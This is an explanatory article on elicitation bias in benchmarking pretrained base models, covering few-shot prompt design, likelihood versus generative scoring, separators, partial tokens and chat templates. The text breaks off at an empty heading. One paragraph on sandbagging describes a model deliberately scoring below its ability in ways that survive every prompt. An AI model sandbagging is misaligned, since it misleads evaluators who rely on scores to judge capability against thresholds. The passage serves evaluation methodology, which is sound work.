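# Elicitation bias when testing the capabilities of pretrained base models

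## What a base model is and what its score measures

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any training that teaches it to follow instructions. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the token that comes next after a given stretch of text. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually go on to post-training, which starts with instruction tuning and often continues with reinforcement learning. Post-training produces the assistants that most people have used. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment, and a long pretraining run yields many of them.

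Researchers test base models and assistants on many of the same benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge or coding. A base model's score is harder to interpret than an assistant's because pretraining does not specifically prepare a model to take a question and return an answer. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability to solve the problems, or that the evaluator framed them badly, cut off the output in the wrong place or misread it. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability it has. When elicitation systematically falls short, the score has an elicitation bias.

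### Why a question can get more questions in reply

A language model assigns a probability $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ to every candidate for the next token $x_t$, given the preceding tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$. Pretraining lowers the average of $-\log P$ over a very large body of text. To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the result.

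The documents in that body of text differ in length, while training runs on sequences of one fixed length, so developers join documents end to end. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) gives the usual construction, which in slightly altered notation is

$$C = d_1\, e\, d_2\, e \dots \mathrm{split}(d_n),$$

where the $d_i$ are documents, $e$ is the end-of-document token and $\mathrm{split}$ cuts the last document so that the sequence comes out at the right length. The end-of-document token, often called EOS, is a special token: a vocabulary item that marks structure. Some recipes add a start token in front of each document, a variant that *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines.

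The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes putting a single end-of-document token at each document's true end and splitting the stream into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. The developers also restrict attention, the mechanism by which a prediction draws on earlier tokens, to tokens in the same document, and they leave the first token of each new document out of the training loss. A model trained this way learns to predict where a document ends, but not how the next one begins. The stopping signal it learns in pretraining therefore marks the end of a document, which is often some way past the end of an answer.

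A base model continues a test question as if it were the start of a document, and many documents that start with a question go on to ask another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also prints a real output from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but a program that takes the final name in the text as the answer, or rejects long replies, would mark only the Tülu output correct.

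A base model sometimes continues a prompt without answering it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) gave three base models of 8 to 12 billion parameters a prompt that asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overloaded pre-med student. Llama-3.1-8B Base wrote another question, about how Clara could decide on her next steps. Gemma-3-12B Base wrote marking instructions, with partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3-8B Base wrote one line introducing an approach to attracting donors. All three are plausible next lines of a worksheet. Cheng, Tian and Xu chose these outputs as illustrations, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. Conversely, when the instruction-tuned versions were given an unfinished sentence to complete, they often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

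### Few-shot prompts and chat templates

The standard remedy is to write a document whose natural next line is the answer. A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples, then the new question in the same format, stopping where the answer belongs. If two solved questions each end in "Correct Answer: (A)" and a third ends in "Correct Answer:", a bracketed letter is by far the most likely continuation. Lambert, in his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives the usual number of examples as three to eight or more. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, usually uses five, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, usually uses eight. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a short prompt leaves a base model with an ambiguous task, and that solved examples resolve the ambiguity. The examples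 can do this without teaching the model any mathematics.

A simpler remedy is to reword the question. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave base models a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question, wrapped in a chat template where the model had one.

A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that turn a conversation into one sequence. In the common design Lambert describes, each message has a marker that opens the turn, the name of a role (system, user or assistant), the text of the message and a marker that closes the turn. The sequence ends just after the opening of an assistant turn, so a tuned model's most likely continuation is a reply followed by the closing marker. Models learn to use these markers through instruction tuning. A base model, in Lambert's account, has only a start token, an end token and a padding token.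 An evaluator can still apply a chat template to a base model, but the model won't necessarily treat the markers as turns.

### Two ways of scoring

An evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to answers supplied in advance, or can read text the model writes.

The first method is likelihood scoring. For a question with context $x$ and candidate answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, Qian and colleagues write the score of answer $i$ as

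$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j}),$$

the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens $a_i^j$, each given the context and the answer's earlier tokens. The question counts as correct if the right answer has the highest score. The candidates can be the full answer texts or just the letters that label them in the prompt.

The second method is generative scoring. The evaluator fixes a decoding rule, such as always taking the most probable token or drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probability. The model writes until it produces a stopping token or reaches a limit. A program called an answer extractor then looks for the final answer in the text, and whatever it extracts is compared with the answer key.

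Lambert reports that exact matching of generated text is standard after post-training, but that likelihood scoring is more common in pretraining evaluation because base models lack the question-and-answer format that exact matching needs. Likelihood scoring reflects the model's preference among the options, while exact matching also depends on whether the model produces one of them unaided. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.02. Likelihood scoring records the answer B, but the remaining 0.78 of the probability lies on other tokens, so a token sampled at that point would most likely not be one of the four letters.

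Likelihood and generative scoring can give very different results for real models, and neither method is simply the accurate one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, gives Gemma-4 a score of 86.6% under likelihood scoring and 45.7% under generative scoring on the same multiple-choice benchmark. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% under likelihood scoring and 85.9% under generative scoring. The audit also covers hosted assistants such as GPT-5.4, so these figures show how much the methods can differ but are not estimates for base models. For base models specifically, *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that the choice of method can reverse rankings. Models whose pretraining data included many questions with answers gain disproportionately under generative scoring, so two models with similar knowledge can have similar likelihood scores but very different generative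 scores.

### What goes into a score

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, put these dependencies into one expression:

$$s = \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}, \pi, \delta, \rho, f_\theta) + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test items, $\pi$ the prompt, $\delta$ the decoding rule, $\rho$ the rule for parsing and scoring the output, and $f_\theta$ the model with its weights $\theta$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the procedure that combines them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The expression does not yield an estimate, as the paper notes, but it is a reminder that the model is only one of the five inputs. The protocol consists of the prompt, the decoding rule with its stopping conditions, and the parsing and scoring rule.

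Qian and colleagues show that changing the test protocol can largely reverse a ranking of base models. They scored six Norwegian base models on the same classification tasks under two setups. Each model had 2 billion weights, and the models differed only in their pretraining data. Both setups used five solved examples and likelihood scoring, but they differed in whether the prompt listed the answer options, whether the score corrected for answer length, which metric was used, and how the researchers rescaled and averaged results across tasks. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the two setups (Kendall's $\tau$) was −0.6, which, with no ties, means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 corpus came first under one setup and last under the other.

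### Elicitation bias and its neighbours

Let $S$ be the score from one run of a protocol and $R$ the reference score: the best score that anyone reaches with the same weights on held-out items within a stated elicitation budget, for instance through repeated sampling or brief training on the task's format. The elicitation bias of the protocol is

$$B = \mathbb{E}[S] - R,$$

where the expectation runs over the choice of test items and any randomness in decoding. A negative value means that the protocol under-measures. Since $R$ depends on the budget, so does $B$, and a bias of zero says only that nobody has yet done better within that budget.

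The error of a single run splits into two parts:

$$S - R = (S - \mathbb{E}[S]) + (\mathbb{E}[S] - R).$$

The first bracket is sampling noise and the second is the bias. Adding runs and items reduces the noise but not the bias. Run-to-run noise is often small. Across three runs of 14 models in the Olmo 3 project, Lambert reports standard deviations of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.22 on MMLU. These are post-training evaluations, so the numbers may not apply to base models. Likelihood scoring has almost no run-to-run noise, so repeating it gives nearly the same score each time, even if that score is badly wrong.

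When a model lacks an ability, its reference score is also low, so a low measured score is accurate. Li and colleagues describe a case of elicitation bias and a case of missing ability. After continued pretraining, a checkpoint's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14. Its outputs often contained the correct answer followed by further text, because an error had removed the end-of-document token from the training loss. Training with the token restored to the loss gave a score of 66.44, higher than before continued pretraining. This fix changed the weights as well as the output, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to elicitation bias in the strict sense, but the correct answers in the overlong outputs are evidence against a loss of reasoning. On AIME2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, the starting checkpoint solved none of the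 problems in 128 attempts at each. That is much better evidence of a missing ability, though it too comes from particular prompts.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, means that a model gives worse answers than it could because something in its training or in the prompt favours doing badly on the test. Elicitation bias can occur without any such tendency. A base model that answers a question with another question is doing what pretraining rewarded, and a better prompt recovers the answer. Sandbagging may persist under every prompt, including those used to set the reference score. The measured and reference scores are then both too low and the calculated bias is near zero, so finding no elicitation bias does not rule out sandbagging.

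### An identity for measured accuracy

For generative scoring, a short identity separates the places where points go missing. Let $G$ be the event that the model gives the correct answer to an item, and $K$ the event that the scorer credits the item. Every credited item falls into one of two groups, those with a correct answer and those without, so

$$P(K) = P(G \cap K) + P(\bar{G} \cap K) = P(G)\,P(K \mid G) + P(\bar{G} \cap K).$$

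Measured accuracy equals the probability that the model answers correctly, times the probability that the scorer credits a correct answer, plus the probability that the model answers incorrectly and the scorer credits the answer.

In an invented example, a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. The extractor finds 84 of those correct answers and misses 36, perhaps because the model kept writing after its answer and the extractor picked up a later number. It also credits 4 of the 80 wrong answers by accident. Measured accuracy is $0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.44$.

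Suppose further that the same weights would score 75% with a better prompt and careful reading of the output, and that this is the reference score. Treating 44% as the expected score, the bias is −31 points. The prompt lowers the score by 15 points (from 75% to 60%), missed correct answers lower it by another 18, and accidental credit raises it by 2. A second model that answers 44% of the questions correctly, with a perfect extractor and a reference score of 44%, would get the same score with no bias.

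Statisticians know the identity from the study of imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it for language models that grade other models' answers, as $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Here $p$ is the measured rate and $\theta$ the true one, $q_1$ is the chance that the grader passes a correct answer and $q_0$ the chance that it fails a wrong one. Solving for the true rate gives

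$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With the invented numbers, $q_1 = 0.70$ and $q_0 = 76/80 = 0.95$, so $\theta = 0.39/0.65 = 0.60$, which is the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ estimated from a calibration set for which the evaluator already has correct labels.

The correction recovers $P(G)$, the 60%, but cannot reach the 75%, because rereading cannot find answers that a poor prompt kept the model from writing. $P(G)$ also includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that guesses evenly among the letters is right a quarter of the time. The identity adds little under likelihood scoring. With a sound answer key there is no text to misread, so the credit factor is 1, the last term is 0, and any elicitation bias affects $P(G)$ through the prompt and the way the evaluator compares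 the options.

### Who tests base weights

Developers test base models most regularly, scoring checkpoints during pretraining and again before post-training. Qian and colleagues describe a typical case in which a developer trains small models on several candidate datasets and picks the dataset whose model scores best. Others test finished weights to decide whether to release them or fine-tune them for their own purposes. A bias that lowers every score equally doesn't matter to a developer who only ranks candidates, though the reversed Norwegian rankings show that the bias is not always equal. It does matter to someone who compares one score with a fixed threshold, because a bias of −31 points can make a model that meets the threshold appear to fall below it.

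## Writing the prompt: examples, separators and whitespace

An evaluator can put one test question into many different documents. The shortest is the question alone:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
```

Lines like this head web pages, quiz lists and forum posts, so a base model might go on with an answer, a second question or a paragraph about the Solar System. An exam page narrows the possibilities, though not towards an answer:

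```
Astronomy test. Choose the best answer.

1. Which planet is closest to the Sun?
 A. Venus
 B. Mercury
 C. Mars
 D. Earth
```

Exam papers rarely print their own answers, so the likeliest next line is question 2. A few-shot prompt has an answer in the right place already (real ones show more than one example):

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. nitrogen
 C. carbon dioxide
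 D. helium
Answer: C

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
 A. Venus
 B. Mercury
 C. Mars
 D. Earth
Answer:
```

The most likely continuation here is a space and a letter, and a model that can answer the question should give most of the probability to B. After the letter, it will probably generate a blank line and a third question, following the prompt's pattern.

### The start token and the framing text

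A model trained with a start token before every document has hardly ever processed text without one, so the evaluator has to put the token in front of the prompt. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) requires this for models that need it, such as Google's Gemma. Only some evaluation software adds the token automatically, so it is worth printing the exact tokens that reach the model.

OLMES is a standard for scoring language models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Gu and colleagues developed it on 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, so its evidence applies directly to base models. The standard puts "Question:" before each question and "Answer:" after it, because these labels make the task clear without relying on the model to follow instructions. It keeps MMLU's original one-line instruction and adds no others. For the two benchmarks that ask for the natural continuation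 of a passage, OLMES drops the labels when the evaluator scores full continuations, so that the prompt is closer to ordinary text.

The framing choice with the largest effect in their results is whether the prompt lists the options. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists them and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze formulation, the prompt has only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options, Falcon-7B scored 25.3% with the options listed and 80.6% without them. The first score is close to chance and, on its own, would suggest that the model knew no science. Llama3-8B did better with the options listed, scoring 79.3% with them and 57.1% without them on the harder ARC-Challenge set. If the better score in each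 pair is the reference, the worse formulation has an elicitation bias of about −55 points for Falcon and −22 for Llama.

The better formulation can also change during a single training run. Gu and colleagues scored checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU. The multiple-choice score stayed near chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already useful. Later in training, the cloze score levelled off and the multiple-choice score overtook it. A developer who tracked only the multiple-choice score would have seen what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge, when the model had largely learned to use the format. OLMES therefore requires both formulations and reports the higher score.

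Evaluators don't always say which formulation they used when they publish a score. Gu and colleagues found two ARC-Challenge scores for Llama3-8B, both labelled "25-shot". A public leaderboard reported 60.2% using the cloze formulation, while Meta's own documentation reported 78.6% using a prompt that listed the answer options.

Longer or more elaborate prompts do not always help base models. In trials by Gu and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for reasoning before the answer or show examples of it, raised the MMLU scores of tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but slightly lowered those of base models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

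### The number, choice and order of examples

OLMES uses five examples for every task. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which using more than five made no meaningful difference. They picked the examples by hand from each benchmark's training set and balanced the answer letters. If four of the five answers were A, a base model could reasonably predict another A, whatever the question.

The order of examples matters too, at least when there are few of them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples greatly changed accuracy, and the best order for one model was often not the best for another. It also cites Bertsch and colleagues (2024), who found that order mattered much less with hundreds of examples in the prompt.

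Small, natural changes to the prompt seem to have little effect on base models' scores. Gu and colleagues rescored five base models on three benchmarks after changing the prompt's wording, its examples or both. The new wording used "A)" instead of "A." and "Correct answer" instead of "Answer", and added a line break before the answer label. The new example sets replaced three of the five examples. Averaging the original and the three variants moved no score by more than 1.4 points from the original, and most moved by less than 1. The largest shift from a single variant was 2.8 points, for Pythia-1B, on a benchmark of 500 questions where the standard error is about 2.2. All of these prompts resembled ones a person might write, and Gu and colleagues expect larger differences from rare symbols or randomly drawn examples.

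### The separator between examples

The most dramatic results come from unnatural formats. The best-known early example is from Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. According to Su and colleagues, they found that formatting alone could change a score by up to 76 points on tasks from SuperNatural-Instructions, a large task collection, though a change that large is not typical.

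Su and colleagues changed only the character between the solved examples, trying 30 options that included the comma, the hash sign, the question mark and the line break. They tested models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and reported the spread between the highest and lowest scores. The models were all instruction-tuned, and each received the examples and the question as one user message inside its chat template.

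| Instruction-tuned model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | MMLU, line break | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 54.0 | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 80.1 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

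For the three smaller models, the MMLU spread ranges from 18.3 to 29.4 points. (Qwen's should be slightly larger than reported, at 25.0, because the full results include a score of 40.1 with a dollar sign.) Su and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't make models more robust. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a wider spread than the 8-billion one on CommonsenseQA and a somewhat narrower one on the other two tests, which supports the claim that robustness doesn't clearly improve with size, but not that it gets worse.

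The line-break column is more relevant in practice, since few evaluators would separate examples with an ampersand. With a line break, the two Llama models scored almost as well as with their best separator. Gemma scored 6 points below its best and Qwen nearly 13 below. The best separator for both was an exclamation mark, which evaluators would be unlikely to try.

Su and colleagues also write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results support this only if different models can use different separators. When the three smaller models all use the same one, Qwen or Gemma always comes first, never Llama.

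One remedy is to name the separator, by adding a line to the prompt saying that the examples are "separated by" that character. This raised the average score over all 30 separators in every case tested, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. On MMLU, Qwen's average rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. The largest gain, for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, is harder to interpret because the original prompt had no introductory line. The new line described the task as well as naming the separator, and either could have helped.

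Naming the separator can also raise the average without making a model more robust. In the full results, it cut Qwen's MMLU spread from 25.0 to 15.7 points but left the larger Llama's roughly unchanged at 16.5. On CommonsenseQA, it more than halved the larger Llama's spread, to 17.9 points, but widened the smaller Llama's from 29.1 to 46.4.

Su and colleagues studied why the separator matters using a lookup task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Their measure of attention to the requested key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This is consistent with the idea that a good separator helps the model find the relevant example, but the evidence comes from one model on an artificial task.

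No one appears to have published a repeat of the separator experiment on base checkpoints, and the result is hard to predict. Base models could be just as sensitive, because they read a few-shot prompt as ordinary text, where line breaks between items are common and ampersands are not. They could also be less sensitive, because the tuned models were given several solved examples inside one user message, a format that Su and colleagues suspect is missing from typical tuning data. Their runs also removed the space that the software normally puts between the answer label and the answer, which may have lowered scores or interacted with the separator.

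Even among tuned models, the effect is not universal. After Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct further ordinary instruction tuning, its MMLU scores with the 30 separators all lay between 57.0% and 58.1%. For base models, it is sensible to use the separator OLMES specifies, two line breaks, and to treat the 18-to-29-point range as a warning rather than an estimate of the bias.

### The answer cue and the last character

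The prompt should end with the colon of "Answer:" and not with a space after it. The reason lies in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " B" with its space is one token and "B" without it is another. A typical tokenizer cuts the two versions of the prompt, each followed by the right answer, like this:

```
Prompt ends at the colon:   [Answer] [:]       then  [ B]
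Prompt ends with a space:   [Answer] [:] [ ]   then  [B]
```

"Answer: B" looks the same on the page whether the space is a separate token or part of the token [ B]. In pretraining, the tokenizer joined the space to the letter, so the model learned that a colon is often followed by [ B] and almost never saw a colon, a lone space and then [B]. A lone space after the colon is therefore evidence that the next character is not a letter. If the prompt ends with that space, the model may give a low probability to the answer it would have written had the prompt ended at the colon.

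Which token is likely to follow a trailing space depends on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues show how two tokenizers split a short arithmetic question. Llama 2's splits " 7" into a space and a "7", while OLMo's keeps them together. With Llama 2, a trailing space should therefore do little damage when the answer is a number and much more when it is a letter.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem and give a general condition for avoiding it:

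$$\mathrm{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \mathrm{encode}(\text{continuation}) = \mathrm{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{continuation}).$$

Tokenizing the prompt and the continuation separately must give the same tokens as tokenizing them together. If it doesn't, the prompt has ended inside a token. In one example, the prompt ends in "natural language processin", where the only sensible next letter is "g", but a small Llama 3.2 model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. The whole phrase had a probability of $4.77 \times 10^{-8}$ with its normal tokens and $1.58 \times 10^{-15}$ with the forced break, which is about 30 million times lower for the same text.

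Xu and colleagues tested the effect of ending a prompt inside a token, using a very easy task. The prompt gave a text, asked for an exact copy and supplied the first part of the copy, which ended either inside a token or at the last token boundary before that point. On Python code, the pretrained checkpoint Gemma-3-4B-PT continued correctly 99.6% of the time from the token boundary and 4.0% of the time from inside the token. OLMo2-1124-7B fell from 99.3% to 6.7%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned the patterns in its tokenizer's output more thoroughly. Copying doesn't test knowledge or reasoning, so these losses don't translate directly into benchmark points, but they show that ending a prompt inside a token can by itself make a model fail at a task it otherwise does almost perfectly.

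In English prose, the problem is easy to avoid by ending the prompt on a complete word or punctuation mark, with no trailing space, because tokens seldom run past the end of a word. It is harder to avoid in coding tests because code tokenizers often join punctuation to the characters that follow. With most of the tokenizers that Xu and colleagues checked, at least half of the punctuation marks in code end inside a longer token. For example, a prompt that stops after a closing bracket may split a token made of the bracket and a colon. An earlier study, *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024), describes the same problem with indentation, where a prompt supplies four spaces and the correct next line needs eight. The tokenizer would have encoded all eight as one token, so the model has trouble adding the missing four.

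*TokEval* (2026) compares models with the same architecture, training data and training budget but different tokenizers. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, models solved an average of 7.5% of problems if their tokenizer had any token that joined punctuation to a following line break, and 22.6% if it had none. Cut tokens may explain this gap, since a prompt that ended between the punctuation and the line break would produce one like it. However, this is a correlation across 18 models, and their tokenizers also differed in other ways.

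An evaluator who can't choose where the prompt ends can correct the ending when the model runs. Token healing removes the prompt's last token and has the model generate a replacement, allowing only continuations that begin with the removed text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised Qwen3-32B's scores on the copying tasks to between 83% and 99%. ByteSampler, an exact method that accounts for every way of splitting the end of the prompt into tokens, reached 100% with at most about one extra run of the model per prompt.

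Whitespace also matters in likelihood scoring, because the evaluator supplies the answers and has to decide whether they start with a space. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the candidates should be " A", " B" and so on. OLMES also puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the label in the list and the letter after "Answer:" are the same token. If a stray space makes all four letters unlikely, the model may still rank them correctly, but the ranking then depends on probabilities it had little training to estimate.

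### Choosing among many prompts

Since so many details can lower a score, it's tempting to try a large number of prompts and report the best result. That overstates ability if the evaluator picks the winner and reports its score on the same items. Let $S_j$ be the score under prompt $j$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j S_j\right] \ge \max_j \mathbb{E}[S_j],$$

because the highest score in any one run is at least as high as the score of whichever prompt is really best. The winner usually owes part of its lead to luck with these particular items.

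The size of the overstatement is easy to estimate in the worst case, where all $J$ prompts are equally good and their errors are independent. With true accuracy $p$ and $n$ items, it is about

$$c_J \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_J$ is the expected maximum of $J$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.56 for two prompts and 2.04 for 30. Thirty prompts, 200 items and a true accuracy of 50% give an overstatement of about 7 points. In practice the prompts share the same items, and a hard item tends to be hard under all of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the figure halves to 3.6 points.

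The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the expected score on the second is the chosen prompt's true accuracy. That may be lower than the best prompt's accuracy, since the search may have picked a worse prompt, but it will not be higher.

The same arithmetic applies to the results above. OLMES picks the better of two formulations using the same items it reports scores on. With 1,000 items, this adds at most about 0.9 points on average, far less than the gaps of 22 and 55 points. Chance alone could produce a spread of about 1.7 points across Su and colleagues' 30 separators on MMLU's 14,042 questions, so it doesn't explain the spreads of 16 points and more. On the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, chance could produce a spread of about 6 points if the errors were independent. Three of the four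 models had spreads no larger than that, so those results are weak evidence that the separator mattered there.

Splitting the items makes the final score less precise, which matters most when there are few of them. Half of a 200-item test leaves 100 items for the final score, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy. With so few items, an evaluator may do better to choose one natural prompt for each formulation beforehand, as OLMES does, and use every item for the score.

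## Using a chat template on base weights

Evaluators who already have software for testing assistants often run base weights through it unchanged, including the chat template. In some published tests, base models scored higher with a template than with solved examples, but in another, a template lowered a score from 69% to zero. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the pretraining text contained anything like the template.

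### What the template adds

Take the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" In Qwen's template, a marker opens the turn, followed by the word "user", a line break, the question and a marker that closes the turn. After another line break come the opening marker again, the word "assistant" and a last line break, and the prompt stops there. Llama 3's template puts a marker on each side of the role word. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists the number that each piece has in the two vocabularies:

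| Piece of the template | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the role word | 128006 | 151644 |
| The word "user" | 882 | 872 |
| The word "assistant" | 78191 | 77091 |
| Marker after the role word | 128007 | none (a line break) |
| Marker that closes the turn | 128009 | 151645 |

The role words in a chat template are ordinary tokens that are common in web text. The markers are special tokens, which developers put at the top end of the vocabulary. Tokenizing ordinary text doesn't normally produce them, so a marker usually appears in a model's training data only if the developers put it there on purpose.

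In most software, adding the tokens that open the assistant's turn is a separate option. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* warns that without them a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. It also warns against adding special tokens twice. Llama's template already begins with the start token, so a tokenizer that adds its own produces two.

Some templates add instructions that the evaluator never wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the tokenizers' templates to format questions for two base diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. The template for LLaDA-8B-Base added only turn markers, while the one for Dream-7B-Base also inserted a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. Qwen's template for mathematics includes a system message with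 instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Comparing that template with a bare question therefore tests the effect of the instructions as well as the markers.

Base weights don't have one correct chat template. Hugging Face's guide gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, with different markers. An evaluator who wants a template for Mistral-7B has to borrow one from a model trained later.

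### Whether the weights have met the markers

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training normally adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the data, so a chat marker that never appears can keep its random initial embedding. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Laguna's tokens for chat turns, reasoning and tool calls kept their random embeddings until mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. An evaluator who applied the chat template to an earlier checkpoint would have surrounded each question with random embeddings.

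In the larger model, M.1, the chat markers' embeddings differed so much from the regular ones that mid-training became unstable. The developers fixed this by setting each marker's embedding to the average embedding of the pieces of its name, then training only the input and output layers for 100 steps. The smaller XS.2 completed mid-training with random marker embeddings, so the damage is hard to predict from the tokens alone.

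Pretraining does affect how likely the model is to write an unused marker. Let $z_v$ be the raw score that the output layer gives token $v$ before it turns scores into probabilities. The loss at position $t$ changes with that score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log P(x_t))}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = x_t],$$

where the last term is 1 if $v$ is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. A marker that never comes next always has a positive rate, so training keeps pushing its score down. The model learns nothing about what the marker means when it reads one, but it does learn not to write one, and an evaluator who relies on the closing marker to end the answer will get text up to the length limit.

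Other developers mix instruction data into pretraining. Qwen's developers write in their Qwen2 report that they did so to improve in-context learning and instruction following. A base model trained this way has seen many requests followed directly by responses. Whether a template will help depends heavily on whether those examples included chat markers, which the report doesn't specify.

A template can also consist of ordinary text. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, starts by describing a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. It asks for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags, then gives "User:", the question, "Assistant:" and an opening reasoning tag. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used this template for Llama-3.1-8B because the model has no pretrained chat tokens, and used Qwen's mathematics template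 for models that support such tokens. The speaker labels are familiar from the many interviews and scripts in pretraining text, but the tags may not be, and their encoding depends on the tokenizer. Laguna's vocabulary has single tokens for reasoning tags, so the opening tag at the end of this "plain-text" template would become an untrained special token.

### Checks before scoring

Finding a template among a base model's files doesn't show that the model can use it, since developers often ship the same tokenizer with base and tuned weights. An evaluator can learn more from the weights themselves:

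| Check | Markers never trained | Markers seen in pretraining | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the token numbers | Single numbers from the special range | Single numbers from the special range | Numbers of ordinary words and punctuation |
| Compare the markers' embeddings with those of unused reserved tokens | Similar | Different | Does not apply |
| Read the probability of the closing marker after a complete answer | Near zero | High, and much lower halfway through the answer | Look for a new "User:" line instead |
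| Replace the markers with unused reserved tokens | Little change in the output | Clear change | Does not apply |

These predictions are based on how training works, not on a published trial of the checks, so it is sensible to run more than one check. The embedding check is the easiest to misread because some models use the same numbers for a token's embedding and its row in the output layer. In those models, training changes the embeddings of even the markers that never occur, because it pushes down their scores. It is therefore more useful to compare a marker's embedding with those of other unused tokens, which training will have changed in much the same way, than with the size of a random vector.

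For the third check, the evaluator writes out the whole turn, including a correct answer, and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. A high probability for the closing marker is good evidence that the model has learned what a turn is. It is weaker evidence that the template helps the model reason, which the evaluator can determine only from scores.

An evaluator can also check any kind of template using questions with known worked solutions. The check compares each solution's average log-probability per token after the template and after the bare question. If the markers act as noise, the solutions should be less likely after the template. A small drop is ambiguous, because the model may assign a lower probability to textbook style in an assistant's reply.

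### Three framings on six base models

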